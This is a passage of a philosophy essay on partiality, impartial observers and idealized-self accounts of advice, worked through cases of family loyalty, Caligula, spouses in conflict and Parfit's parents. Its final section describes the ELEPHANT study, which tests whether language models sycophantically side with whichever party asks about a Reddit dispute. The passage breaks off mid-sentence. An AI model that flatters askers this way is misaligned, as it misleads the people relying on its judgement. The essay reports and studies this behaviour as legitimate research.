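If Ana stays, the world will be worse by 3. Under this rule, a permission to favour herself doesn't allow her to stay, because she would be better off by 4 if she went. She needs a permission to favour her father, which Lange lists separately in *The Ethics of Partiality*. If she may give extra weight only to his loss, she must multiply it by at least 1.5 for the 6 he would lose to match the 9 that she and the strangers would gain.

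Lange also describes a more controversial permission, to give up a large benefit so that someone else can have a smaller one. Suppose the strangers didn't exist and Ana's father would lose only 2 if she left. By staying, she would give up 4 so that he could keep 2, which would lower the total. Scheffler's rule doesn't allow this, yet few people would say that she had done something wrong. But if closeness justifies favouritism, and everybody is closest to herself, it is not obvious why she may favour her father over herself.

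Two objections are more serious. Scheffler bases the permission on the natural independence of the personal point of view, meaning that people care about their own lives out of all proportion to those lives' importance in the world. Kagan objects that this explains why people would like such a permission but does not show that they have it.

The second problem is that the rule treats doing harm and declining to help alike. Suppose a candidate could get a job by spreading a lie about a rival, and that she would gain 3 while the rival lost 9. The lie would make the world 6 worse, and honesty would leave her 3 worse off, so the rule permits the lie if M is at least 2. Anyone who sets M at 3 to protect people from demanding jobs must also permit the lie, unless they add a separate rule against harming people. Scheffler wants some limits on the projects the permission protects, but doubts there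 is a good argument for a general rule that forbids harming someone even when the harm would produce the best outcome.

Bernard Williams's story of George shows that some people want more than permission. George is a chemist who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, which will go to someone who would work harder on the weapons if he refuses. George would do more good by accepting. Scheffler's rule might allow him to refuse, depending on how much he would have to sacrifice by accepting. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, George thinks it would be wrong to accept, not merely that he may refuse. His idealized self would probably agree, if his objection didn't rest on a mistake, whereas an observer who counted only the consequences would want him to take the job.

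### Wolf's case against moral saints

Allowing people to do less than the best still suggests that an ideal person would do what is best. In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf denies that it would be good for people to live up to this ideal. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

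Wolf's reason is partly that somebody who spends every free hour raising money for the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. None of these is essential to a good life, but a life with nothing like them would be strangely barren. The saint would also have trouble with some kinds of humour, since sarcastic wit depends on some resignation about people's faults, and the saint is supposed to look for the best in people and try to help them improve. Wolf thinks the problem with this life remains whether the saint lives it happily or reluctantly, out of duty, because a happy saint seems to be missing something that other people love, while a reluctant one seems to be suppressing his own love of it.

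Wolf responds by denying that moral reasons always override other reasons, not by making morality less demanding. She thinks we also judge lives from what she calls the point of view of individual perfection, which concerns what makes a person's life interesting and excellent and provides reasons of its own. A young oboist who asks whether to audition for an orchestra or train as a nurse may learn that nursing would be morally better and still not know what to do. Wolf's view therefore makes it harder to treat an impartial observer's approval as the final answer to a career question, even if the observer is never wrong about morality.

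An impartialist can reply that wanting one's friends to be charming is no evidence about what they ought to do. The oboist's company benefits friends, not the patients who needed a nurse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some defenders of demanding moral views who say that if we don't do as much good as we can, the fault is ours, not the theory's. Peter Singer uses the example of a child drowning in a pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer argues that if distance and the number of other people who could help make no moral difference, we must also make similar sacrifices for people we will never meet.

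The pond example is a good argument against doing nothing. It doesn't show that we must become saints, because losing some clothes is a small sacrifice and giving up the oboe for life is a large one. Singer recognises that the example can't support as strong a duty as the one he prefers. A milder impartialist reply is that people who tried to be saints would often give up or do it badly, so they may do more good in the long run if they have hobbies. This would let the oboist keep playing, but only to stay useful, whereas oboists usually value music for other reasons.

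### Seeing one's own problem from outside

People who want to think clearly about a career often try to imagine that it is somebody else's. The psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested whether this helps in "Exploring Solomon's Paradox" (2014), named after the king who judged wisely for others but managed his own life badly. In three experiments with 693 participants, they asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own, as measured by how far they recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other points of view, looked for compromise and allowed that things might change.

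In the second and third experiments, the researchers also told some people to think about the situation in the first person, using words such as "I" and "me", and others to do so from a distance, using "he" or "she". Those who did so from a distance reasoned roughly as wisely about their own problem as about a friend's. The third experiment compared adults aged 20 to 40 with adults aged 60 to 80 and found similar results in both groups.

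In 2012 Kross and Grossmann published a related experiment with people looking for work during a recession. Those who considered their career prospects from a distance were more likely to recognise what they didn't know and to expect circumstances to change. In 2021 Grossmann and other colleagues reported two preregistered experiments in which people kept diaries about their daily lives. Writing in the third person improved their reasoning about their own conflicts, first over a month and then, with new participants, over a week. The diary experiments support distancing as a remedy, but they don't repeat the original comparison between one's own problems and a friend's.

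People reasoned better when they stepped back from themselves, but that isn't evidence for the impartial observer over the idealized self. The experiments measured how well people reasoned, and nobody knew which decision would have been right. Humility and attention to other points of view are equally useful for finding out what an impartial observer would approve of and what one's idealized self would want. Ana could write "Ana has an offer in another city", notice that she has been exaggerating how lonely she would be there, and still give her father a weight of 1.

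Distance might also change how much weight a person gives each consideration. After a week of writing about herself in the third person, Ana might find that her father seemed like anybody's father and decide to go. An impartial observer who counted everyone equally would think she had overcome a bias, but her idealized self might think she had lost sight of the person she most wanted to consider.

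## Loyalty to family and friends: can an impartial observer approve of it?

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a palace on fire and a rescuer who can save only one of the two people inside. One is Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is planning a book that will make thousands of readers wiser and better, and the other is his chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) reprints.

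Godwin reached this answer by imagining a judge. Cottingham's *The ethical credentials of partiality* quotes Godwin's advice to put ourselves in the place of "an impartial spectator, of an angelic nature", who looks down on us without our prejudices. If that spectator would have people leave their mothers to die in a fire, many readers will want a different judge.

Bernard Williams discussed a less extreme case in *Moral Luck* (1981). A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A theory that starts from impartiality might well allow him to save her, but his full reason would then be that she is his wife and that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams thought this gave the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

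Godwin's spectator condemns love when it conflicts with impartiality, and the judge in Williams's example only tolerates it, so it would be strange for Ana to consult either of them about her father.

### Impartial judges and impartial acts

Godwin moves quickly from a judge who has no favourites to the conclusion that nobody else may have any. A definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what is wrong with this. According to Gert, a person is impartial in some respect towards a group if her actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group they benefit or harm. So we always have to ask towards whom someone is impartial, and in what respect. A professor may treat her five children alike, and all the applicants for a job alike, while looking after her own children much better than anyone else's.

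Firth's observer is impartial, but this doesn't determine what he approves of. He might approve of parents putting their own children first. He would then approve of it in Ana's father, the employer and every other parent, so his approval wouldn't depend on who the parent was, and he would remain disinterested. Similarly, a referee can favour neither team and still want both to try to win. The political philosopher Brian Barry described this combination as first-order partiality with second-order impartiality.

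Brandt once doubted that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. That would be a good objection to a judge who wanted nothing at all, but Firth's observer lacks only interests in particular people and things. He can also approve of loyalty without being loyal to anyone.

However, "Everyone should favour members of their own race" names nobody in particular either. If disinterestedness were the only test, an observer could approve of racial loyalty as easily as of family loyalty. To approve only of family loyalty, he needs to find a relevant difference between families and races. One plausible difference is that small children need somebody in particular to get up for them at night. Another is that people usually know what their own relatives need. The observer also vividly imagines what each practice is like for the people it leaves out, which should count heavily against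 racial favouritism.

Family loyalty also leaves people out. Lange describes an objection in which three people, A, B and C, start out owing one another the ordinary duties of strangers. A and B then become close. C now gets fewer favours from them and loses out whenever they can't help everyone, and their duties to each other will sometimes override their duties to him. A and B were already better off because they have each other. One reply is that they owe each other more without owing C any less. This may be true of their duties, but A still has limited free time, and a childless old man in Ana's town may get fewer visits because his neighbours are busy with their own parents.

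An observer who approves of family loyalty will probably approve of it within limits. He could want parents to feed their own children first and still object when a judge lets off his own nephew. He would also have to consider Derek Parfit's point that parents who each put their own children first can leave all the children worse off.

### Ranking outcomes and approving of conduct

Godwin's spectator compares the ways the fire could end and tells the rescuer to bring about the best one. Another observer might instead judge kinds of conduct, such as looking after one's parents. Brad Hooker makes a related distinction between using impartial benevolence to guide each decision directly and using an impartial standpoint to assess moral rules for people to follow. He prefers to assess rules, and expects the best ones to leave a lot of room for partiality.

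The two observers can disagree about Ana even if both care only about welfare. An observer who ranks outcomes wants her to go, because that would raise total welfare by 3. But suppose her town has 1,000 elderly parents, and each year twenty of their children get an offer like hers. If all twenty go, the gain is 60. However, if everyone knows that children there leave whenever that would raise total welfare even slightly, every parent may feel a little less secure. A loss of 0.1 each would total 100, more than the gain. An observer who judges the general practice would therefore want children to stay, even though Ana's own departure, which nobody else would notice, would do more good than harm.

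These figures are invented, and if each parent lost less than 0.06, the practice of leaving would have the better result. They show only that two impartial judges with the same facts and the same concern for everyone can give Ana opposite answers.

An observer who judges conduct also has to decide how to describe it. Ana's choice could be described as leaving a sick parent, as taking a job that relieves suffering, or perhaps as leaving only after finding a good nurse and promising to visit every other weekend. The observer might disapprove of the first and approve of the other two. Adding detail makes the description fairer to Ana, but with enough detail it would fit nobody else, and the observer would be back to judging a single act.

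Even in the fire, impartiality doesn't necessarily lead to Godwin's answer. The philosopher John Taurek thought that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others should toss a coin, to give everyone an equal chance. Most philosophers disagree with him, but tossing a coin is impartial.

Godwin's spectator prefers the archbishop partly because he considers some people more valuable than others. Cottingham argues that a detached judge who wants the best for humanity has no obvious reason to disagree. He imagines Gerard, a football hooligan with no talents, who spends his evenings drinking and sometimes goes out to kick people in the head. If a bus ran Gerard over, a spectator watching the planet from above might not think anything of value had been lost. The people most likely to see value in Gerard's life are his relatives and friends, if he has any. This is a problem for anyone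 who thinks only an impartial standpoint can teach people to respect strangers, because Gerard may get more consideration from his mother than from an impartial spectator.

### Smith's spectator and the family

Smith's spectator imagines himself in other people's situations instead of adding up their welfare, so he can approve of love without first working out what it is good for. In *Of the Order in Which Individuals Are Recommended by Nature* (Standard Ebooks), Smith argues that affection is "nothing but habitual sympathy". People who live in the same house get used to imagining one another's feelings, and do it more precisely than they could for a stranger. Smith thinks blood has little to do with it, and that the mysterious force drawing together relatives who have never met exists only in tragedies and romances.

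Relatives usually live together and grow fond of each other, so people come to expect them to, and the expectation becomes a general rule about how relatives ought to feel. Neighbours see a child who has no reverence for its parents as a monster. A spectator who imagined Ana's years of Sunday lunches with her father would share her reluctance to leave, and so approve of it.

Smith thinks some family ties deserve more loyalty than others. He thinks love for one's children is naturally stronger than love for one's parents, and ought to be, because people can hope for everything from a child and very little from an old man. He also thinks loyalty to distant relatives depends on the kind of society. Highland chiefs used to treat the poorest man of the clan as a cousin, since the clan had to defend itself. Where the law protects everyone, relatives scatter, and after a few generations their families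 forget they were ever related.

Smith gives no rule for settling conflicts between loyalties, and doubts that a precise one is possible. He leaves the decision to "the man within the breast", his phrase for the imagined spectator. His example comes from Voltaire's play *The Orphan of China*. Zamti is willing to let the Tartars kill his own child to save the last heir of his former rulers. His wife, Idame, takes the child back, although this risks exposing his plan. Smith says that we admire Zamti's magnanimity, and that we pardon and even love Idame's tenderness.

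This is a good answer to Godwin, because an impartial person can evidently do more than tolerate a mother who puts her child before the state. It helps Zamti and Idame much less, because they want opposite things for the same child and an impartial person would approve of both parents. Perhaps each of them may do as they wish, but the child can't be both handed over and kept. Ana's choice is similarly unsettled, since a spectator might admire her if she went and love her if she stayed.

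### Railton on Juan and Linda

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) tried to show that there is room for love even if the right act is always the one with the best outcome. He begins with John, who looks after his wife, Anne, very well. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to help, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because she probably hoped that he did it at least partly for her.

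Juan is just as attentive to his wife, Linda, but when a friend remarks on it he says, "I love Linda. I even like her." He doesn't mention the wider good until the friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. He then says that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out.

Railton uses this contrast to separate a standard for judging acts from a method for choosing them. Juan can accept objective consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good, without accepting subjective consequentialism, the view that people should always choose by trying to work out what would do the most good. So he can do things for Linda simply because he loves her. He would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible, but he doesn't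 have to think about that while he is with her. Railton compares him to a tennis player who plays better once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game. The player still wants to win, and would have given up the new approach if it hadn't worked.

In Railton's harder version of the example, Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip, though he knows that sending the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton concludes that Juan did the wrong thing. But he adds that a man who would have sent the money instead would have to be less devoted to his wife, and might become so cynical and self-centred that he did less good over his whole life. So Juan should have the kind of character that sometimes leads him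 to act wrongly, even knowingly.

Railton softens this by explaining that "not right" means only that a better act was available, and that whether to blame Juan is a separate matter. His standard still makes advice rather odd. If Juan asks, "Should I go and see Linda?", the correct answer is no, yet an adviser who wants the best for the world should hope that Juan is the sort of man who would go anyway.

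One could avoid this by judging acts by the character they come from. Robert Adams described a view on which we have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of us. If that conscience would send Juan to Linda, he should go. Railton rejects this view because the most useful conscience may occasionally demand something that makes the world worse, and he thinks obeying it would then be wrong. An impartial observer would side with Railton if they ranked outcomes, and with Adams if they approved of people's characters instead.

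### Whether general benefits are the right reason

Juan doesn't have one thought too many on his way to see Linda, but he could state that thought if a friend asked. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentifies the problem. They think relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, so a consequentialist's underlying commitments can be a problem even if he acts from affection. Suppose a colleague enjoys having lunch with you and never thinks about his career while he eats. If he would drop you as soon as you lost your influence, you would hesitate to call him a friend.

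Railton had pointed out that almost every commitment is conditional. A woman can love her husband and still be prepared to leave him if he becomes cruel. Anyone who objects to Juan's condition therefore has to show that this particular condition would spoil his marriage. That demand is fair, and the objector can point to a difference between the two cases. The woman would leave because of what her husband had become, whereas Juan might reconsider his marriage because he had discovered a much better way to help other people, even if Linda had not changed.

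*The Alienation Objection*, on the website utilitarianism.net, describes another reply, which it calls the subsumption strategy. On this approach, a utilitarian's concern for everyone includes direct concern for particular people. To want everyone to be happy, John has to want Anne to be happy, and he can want it for her own sake. This makes him less cold, but he would want everyone else's happiness just as directly, and Anne presumably hoped to matter more to him than other people do.

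A defender can partly answer the complaint about how people think when they decide by separating the standard for right action from the method of deciding. Another complaint is about what makes loyalty right. Suppose people would be slightly happier overall if trained carers looked after all old people and children felt nothing special for their parents. If loyalty is right only because of its general benefits, then in that society a daughter who sat with her dying father would have no better reason to be there than anyone else who could do the job. Many people would think she still had a better reason, because he was her father, even if others in that society no longer recognized it.

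Simon Keller, whom Lange quotes, says it would be depressing if we were systematically wrong about our reasons whenever we acted out of special concern for someone. He concludes that our motives can sometimes be a guide to our reasons. Philosophers who derive family duties from more general ones deny that the justification for a duty has to match what moves people to fulfil it. Lange thinks the two sides have reached an impasse. Keller's argument seems to have some force, but not enough to settle the matter, since people have had warm and sincere motives for some very bad customs.

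Firth's theory is less vulnerable to this complaint than Godwin's or Railton's, because his observer can approve of loyalty for reasons other than its benefits. The observer reacts to the facts, and he might react simply to the fact that the old man is ill and the woman is his daughter. He would react the same way to any similar father and daughter. In that case he and Ana respond to the same fact, although she would say "my father".

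### The son who would not care

Ana's idealized self shares her loyalty, so appealing to it causes no problem in her case. Problems arise with people who love their family and friends too little or too much.

Ben, whose idealized self would take the job, is one of those who love too little. Suppose his father raised him alone, worked nights to support him and never treated him badly. Ben is not very interested in him, and would be no more interested if he knew everything and reasoned perfectly. If the wishes of Ben's idealized self settle what he should do, he can leave with a clear conscience, and his father has no grounds for complaint.

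One response is that full information would affect Ben more than he expects. He would have to imagine vividly what those nights were like, and this would soften many sons. But the theory doesn't guarantee that it would soften all of them. Another response is to consult the idealized self only on prudential questions, as Railton does, but then Ben has to look elsewhere to find out what he owes his father.

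Railton observes that people in close relationships often develop a sense of duty that can outlast their affection. When love runs out, he thinks the right thing is to do what they would have done out of love. This sense of duty would help an exhausted daughter through a bad week, but it wouldn't help Ben much, because he has little affection in the first place.

Smith deals with Ben better. He considers fathers and sons who were separated when the son was a baby and who meet again once he has grown up. Dutiful fathers and sons regard each other as "persons to and from whom certain affections are due", and their respect for the general rule makes them behave much as if they had those affections. Smith admits that they often find they have little in common and see less and less of each other. Vain or dissolute people ignore the rule altogether, but the spectator can still judge them by it.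 Smith also thinks that nobody has a better claim on our kindness than someone who has already been kind to us, so his spectator could distinguish Ben's father from one who had walked out. Ben's idealized self would treat the two differently only if Ben already felt differently about them.

Ben may object that he never chose his father. Lange calls this the voluntarist objection and lists three possible replies: duties to parents rest on something like a promise, they resemble contracts in some important way, or people can acquire duties without consenting to them. The first reply is hard to apply here, because it is hard to see what a baby could have promised. The third is closest to what most people believe, though it means Ben can owe a lot in return for care he was too young to refuse.

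A person can also be too loyal. Railton mentions parents who favour one child inordinately and friends who indulge each other's destructive habits. Full information would correct a mother who favoured her son because she wrongly thought he was the needier child, but it might not correct one who knew he wasn't and favoured him anyway. If it didn't, his sister could appeal to an impartial observer but not to her mother's idealized self.

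### Where duties within relationships come from

An observer can approve of Ana's staying because he thinks it is permitted or because he thinks it is required. Lange separates permissions to favour people from duties to favour them, and explains that our duties are stronger to people close to us than to strangers. We have to sacrifice more to fulfil duties to people close to us. A mother may have to risk her life to pull her son out of a river, but not to pull out a stranger. Duties to those close to us can also take precedence when a stranger's need is somewhat more urgent, and they sometimes override other duties more easily. For instance, it may be permissible to harm somebody slightly to get badly needed help for one's child, but wrong to do so for a stranger.

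Philosophers have three main accounts of where partiality comes from. The one Williams made famous is that it comes from a person's projects. Some projects are so central to someone's life that without them she might see no reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. This account fits the idealized self closely, but it is better at explaining why Ana may look after her father than why she must. Somebody who gives up the drums wrongs nobody, and if Ana's father were only one of her projects, she could give him up without wronging anyone too. Defenders reply that people share some projects, and that someone who abandons a shared project lets the others down. This is convincing for married couples and business partners, but it hardly applies to Ben and his father, because Ben never really joined in.

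On another account, the reasons come from the relationship itself. Niko Kolodny thinks that personal relationships are valuable for their own sake and that this creates special obligations. An impartial observer could recognise this value in any family, even one where nobody appreciates it. Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of reasons. That suits the idealized self, because it starts from what the person in the relationship values. It may give Ben no reasons, since he doesn't value his relationship with his father. Critics add that people who look after someone rarely think about the relationship; Ana is more likely to be thinking about whether her father is warm enough.

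On Keller's own account, Ana's reasons come from her father himself, with his pain, his jokes and his fear of the dark. His being her father is a background condition, which Keller calls an enabler, that allows these facts to be reasons for her in particular. Similarly, being able to swim isn't a reason to rescue anybody, but a bystander who can't swim has no reason to jump in.

Keller's account seems to suit an impartial observer best. The observer can see everything about Ana's father that Ana can, and can approve of her responding to it because she is the one in a position to do so. The account also gives Ben a reason, because his father's pain is real whether or not Ben cares, and Ben is his son. But a stranger's pain is equally real. Lange reports the criticism that this view doesn't show why family should come before strangers, and instead leaves strangers with no claim on us in the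 first place. Some philosophers therefore combine the accounts, holding that a relationship strengthens reasons a person would have anyway.

### How people judge those who help strangers

All these arguments rely on reactions to imaginary cases, and philosophers may not react as other people do. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) tested how people judge those who favour their relatives. In its five online experiments, more than 1,300 volunteers evaluated stories about people who helped others or failed to, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes a 'Good Samaritan' Good?*.

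McManus and colleagues found that participants thought better of a person, and trusted him more, if he helped a stranger than if he helped a relative. But if he could have helped either, they thought worse of him for choosing the stranger than for choosing the relative. They also judged people more harshly for neglecting a relative than for neglecting a stranger. The researchers found that all these patterns were explained by whether participants thought the person had met an obligation or broken one.

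This explains an apparent contradiction. A man gets little credit for helping his mother because people expect it of him, and more for helping a stranger because that is something extra. But if he leaves his mother without help to do it, he has failed to give her what he owed her, and the favour to the stranger doesn't make up for that.

The participants resemble impartial observers in one respect, since they had no connection with the people in the stories. They still objected to someone who would leave his own mother in the burning house. This counts against the idea that only people with a personal stake approve of partiality. This matters especially for Firth, because his observer is otherwise a normal human being, and the experiments are evidence about how normal people react when they aren't involved.

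These ratings are weak evidence of how the participants would react if they knew everything and could imagine every effect on everyone. A short story tells them very little about the stranger's life, and a vivid description of what happened to him afterwards might change their ratings. Godwin could also say that the participants have a stake, because nearly all of them have relatives they would like to be able to rely on. And they were rating how good and trustworthy a person was, not whether he did what he should have done. Railton, for example, thinks Juan did the wrong thing but would probably still give him a high score.

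"Relative" is also a broad category, covering both a twin sister and a cousin one has never met. *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations* (McManus, Mason and Young, 2021) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments on family obligations, with 1,310 participants in total, one of which varied how closely people were related genetically. Smith would have wanted the experiments to also vary whether relatives had grown up in the same house.

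In these studies people judged somebody else. The Psychonomic Society's *Am I my brother's keeper* describes work by Lee and Holyoak on a question much closer to "Should I report my brother?" Participants considered wrongdoing by either a brother or a stranger and said whether they would go to the police. In one experiment Lee and Holyoak made the facts too clear for participants to persuade themselves that a brother hadn't really done anything wrong. They based their view of what had happened on those facts, but were still less willing to report a brother than a stranger.

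Lee and Holyoak take this as a sign that people feel a duty to protect their family. That may be right, though someone who feels no such duty might also keep quiet because he loves his brother or fears their mother's reaction. An impartial observer might approve of the silence if it came from loyalty and the offence was small. But the observer would also have to consider the victim, who probably has a family too.

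## Askers with bad aims, and askers on opposite sides

Ben doesn't care much about his father, but he doesn't wish him any harm. Some people wish harm on others, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an extreme case, the "ideally coherent Caligula". This version of the Roman emperor aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has his facts right, pictures his victims' pain vividly and reasons perfectly about how to cause more of it. If he asks whether to have the prisoners tortured tonight, his idealized self will want him to, because there is no error to correct.

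Sharon Street discussed the example in a 2009 paper and accepted this result. On Street's view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so this Caligula does have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would still have every reason to lock him up. But someone who wanted nothing except other people's pain would be much stranger than any actual tyrant. Real tyrants also want admiration, safety and company, and their cruelty tends to deprive them of these things, so we are used to thinking that they have made a mistake.

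An impartial observer would condemn the torture, but only because Firth requires him to be otherwise normal. Caligula could meet all the other requirements, since he has no preference about who suffers and no grudge against anyone. The observer's verdict therefore depends on ordinary human feelings, and Caligula could ask why those feelings should have any authority over him.

### Would ideal agents agree?

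Most people want to say that Caligula has failed to meet some standard that applies to him too. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Michael Smith warns against sliding from rational criticism to moral criticism. A man who knowingly does someone grievous harm is open to moral criticism if he could have stopped himself, but it is a separate question whether he also reasoned badly.

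In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith had hoped to show that such a man would have reasoned badly. He argued that something is desirable only if everyone would want it once their desires could withstand criticism. For that, people would need true beliefs about how to achieve their ends, a vivid imagination and a coherent set of desires. He added that their desires must converge, because otherwise what is desirable would depend on what each person happened to want at the start.

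The theory requires every *possible* being whose desires withstood criticism to want the same things. Even if everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident, because a different population might have agreed on something else. So even an imaginary Caligula threatens the theory. If his cruelty could withstand criticism, not every such being would want to spare people pain, and sparing people pain would therefore not be desirable for anyone, including people who already want to do it.

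Michael Smith expected argument to lead people to agree. As they got better at critical thinking, they would give up beliefs about what is desirable that they couldn't support, and their desires would change to match. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he calls his attempt to show this a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names are barely disguised versions of Singer and Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up thinking that morality rests on a kind of contract.

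To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know whose premises deserve belief. We can't say that the better premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle what is desirable. In 1994 Smith tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he had no way of identifying them without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

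His new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of things have a built-in standard for what makes a good member of the kind. A parasite, for example, is better as a parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host. Agents form beliefs and act on them to satisfy their desires, so an ideal agent would do this reliably and not just by luck.

An agent's later desires threaten that reliability because they may lead him to undo what he is planning now, and other people threaten it because they may get in his way. Other people won't be a problem if they want compatible things, if he can dominate them or if they can't reach him, but any of these conditions could easily fail. The historical Caligula dominated Rome until officers of his own guard killed him. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would want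 not to interfere when other people do so, provided those people aren't interfering with anyone else. They would also live among other ideal agents. A person who lacks these desires falls short as an agent, so coherence alone would not make Caligula ideal.

This probably would not trouble Caligula. His safety depends on other people's reluctance to interfere with him, not on his own reluctance to interfere with them, so he would do best if everyone else had Smith's two desires and he had neither. Smith can reply that the same standard must apply to all agents. But Caligula might then ask why he should care about being a good example of an agent, and Smith says he has not shown that his account of an ideal agent is the best one.

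Smith also now expects much less agreement. He thinks ideal agents would all want to help and not interfere but may otherwise want quite different things, and that he was wrong in 1994 to demand more. He leaves vague how much helping and not interfering should count against doing what one likes, and suggests that people settle this partly by agreeing on social rules. If the argument works, Ben has a reason to help his father whatever he feels about him, but it doesn't show whether that reason is strong enough to keep him at home.

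### What is good for Caligula

A defender can reply more simply that Railton offered the idealized self only as an account of a person's good. If Caligula is asking whether torture is right, he needs an impartial standard, and the answer is no. If he is asking whether torture would be good for him, the answer may be yes.

The second answer has some merit, though many people dislike it. Successful tyrants outrage us partly because they seem to benefit from their cruelty. If cruelty were always bad for the cruel person, no tyrant would really get away with it.

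Street can't give this reply, because her theory is about what people have reason to do. The reply also doesn't help someone who asks what to do all things considered, because it gives two answers and no way to combine them. But on this view, an adviser could know exactly which entertainment would please Caligula most and still have an excellent moral reason not to tell him. Similarly, the filters on the artificial moral advisor restrict what the software will recommend without changing what would be good for the user.

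### Two spouses with one adviser

Askers who mean no harm can still want incompatible things. Nora has a job offer in another city, while her husband, Sam, has his workshop and most of his friends where they live now. They consult the same adviser without telling each other. Nora asks whether she should insist on moving, and Sam asks whether he should insist on staying.

Suppose that moving would raise Nora's welfare by 5 and lower Sam's by 4, and that each of them, fully informed, would count the other's welfare half as much as their own. Nora's idealized self values the move at 5 − 2 = 3, while Sam's values it at −4 + 2.5 = −1.5. An adviser who uses the idealized-self standard can therefore tell Nora that she should insist on moving and Sam that he should insist on staying.

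Loving each other more would help Sam and Nora agree, up to a point. If Sam gave more than 0.8 times as much weight to Nora's welfare as to his own, he would want to move too. But if each gave more than 1.25 times as much weight to the other's welfare as to their own, they would disagree again, with Sam insisting on moving for Nora's sake and Nora insisting on staying for his.

An observer who adds up welfare gets +1 for moving, whoever asks. He concludes that the couple should move, so Nora may press for it and Sam should give way, and these verdicts are consistent. An observer like Adam Smith's might sympathise with both spouses, and could approve of each arguing their case as hard as they can, but he couldn't approve of the couple both moving and staying. He would also have to judge both spouses by the same facts. If he thinks Nora has a stronger claim because she has already moved twice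 for Sam's work, those moves must also weaken Sam's claim when Sam asks.

The adviser who tells both Nora and Sam to insist does not contradict himself, because "Nora should insist" and "Sam should insist" can both be true. A chess coach can likewise teach two pupils to beat each other. Each has the agent-relative aim of winning, and the coach makes no mistake by helping both, although only one can succeed. Defenders of the idealized self can say the same about Nora and Sam, since people want different things and an accurate account of what each has reason to do will sometimes set them against each other.

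### Parfit's parents

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes cases in which following such advice leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. Suppose two parents each care only about how their own child does. They can't communicate, and each must choose between giving their own child 4 units of benefit and giving the other parent's child 6.

| | Other parent favours their own child | Other parent favours your child |
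|---|---|---|
| **You favour your own child** | Yours gets 4, theirs gets 4 | Yours gets 10, theirs gets 0 |
| **You favour their child** | Yours gets 0, theirs gets 10 | Yours gets 6, theirs gets 6 |

Your child gets 4 more if you favour your own, whatever the other parent does, and the same is true for the other parent. But each child gets 4 if you both do this, and 6 if neither of you does.

More information doesn't solve the problem. Each parent's idealized self could know the whole table and what the other parent will do, and still want her to favour her own child. Caring about the other child would help, since a parent who counted that child's welfare for more than two thirds as much as her own child's would give the 6. An observer who adds up welfare would tell both parents to give the 6, because each parent who switches raises the total by 2.

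Unlike the chess players, both parents fail to get what they could have had. Parfit thought this was a real objection to the common moral view that parents ought to put their own children first. A morality is meant for everyone, and in this case, if everyone follows the common view successfully, the aims it gives them are less well achieved. He concluded that we should revise the view for such cases. He didn't think the problem refuted the theory that each person should pursue her own interests, since that theory tells individuals what is rational for them and isn't a code for a group. A defender of the common moral view can answer that parents should make an agreement when they can, and that a parent who can't rely on anyone else does nothing wrong by looking after her own child.

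The problem becomes more pressing when one system advises many people. A friend who advises one parent has to take the other parent's choice as given. If a single system gives both parents the same advice and they follow it, either both favour their own child or neither does, so the children get either 4 each or 6 each. Whoever decides how the system answers chooses between these outcomes, and both parents would prefer 6 each.

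Even so, if one parent asks which option would be better for her child, the true answer is to favour that child. A system that told her otherwise to get the better result would mislead her. It could instead answer truthfully, add that both children would do better if the parents made a deal, and help them make one.

### Chatbots that clear both sides

Advice that favours whoever is asking is already common. In *ELEPHANT* (2026, first released in 2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested whether language models take the asker's side in a quarrel, whichever party that is. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole", choosing posts where the forum had decided that the poster was not at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view, then gave both versions to 11 models, which could answer only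 that the narrator was or was not at fault.

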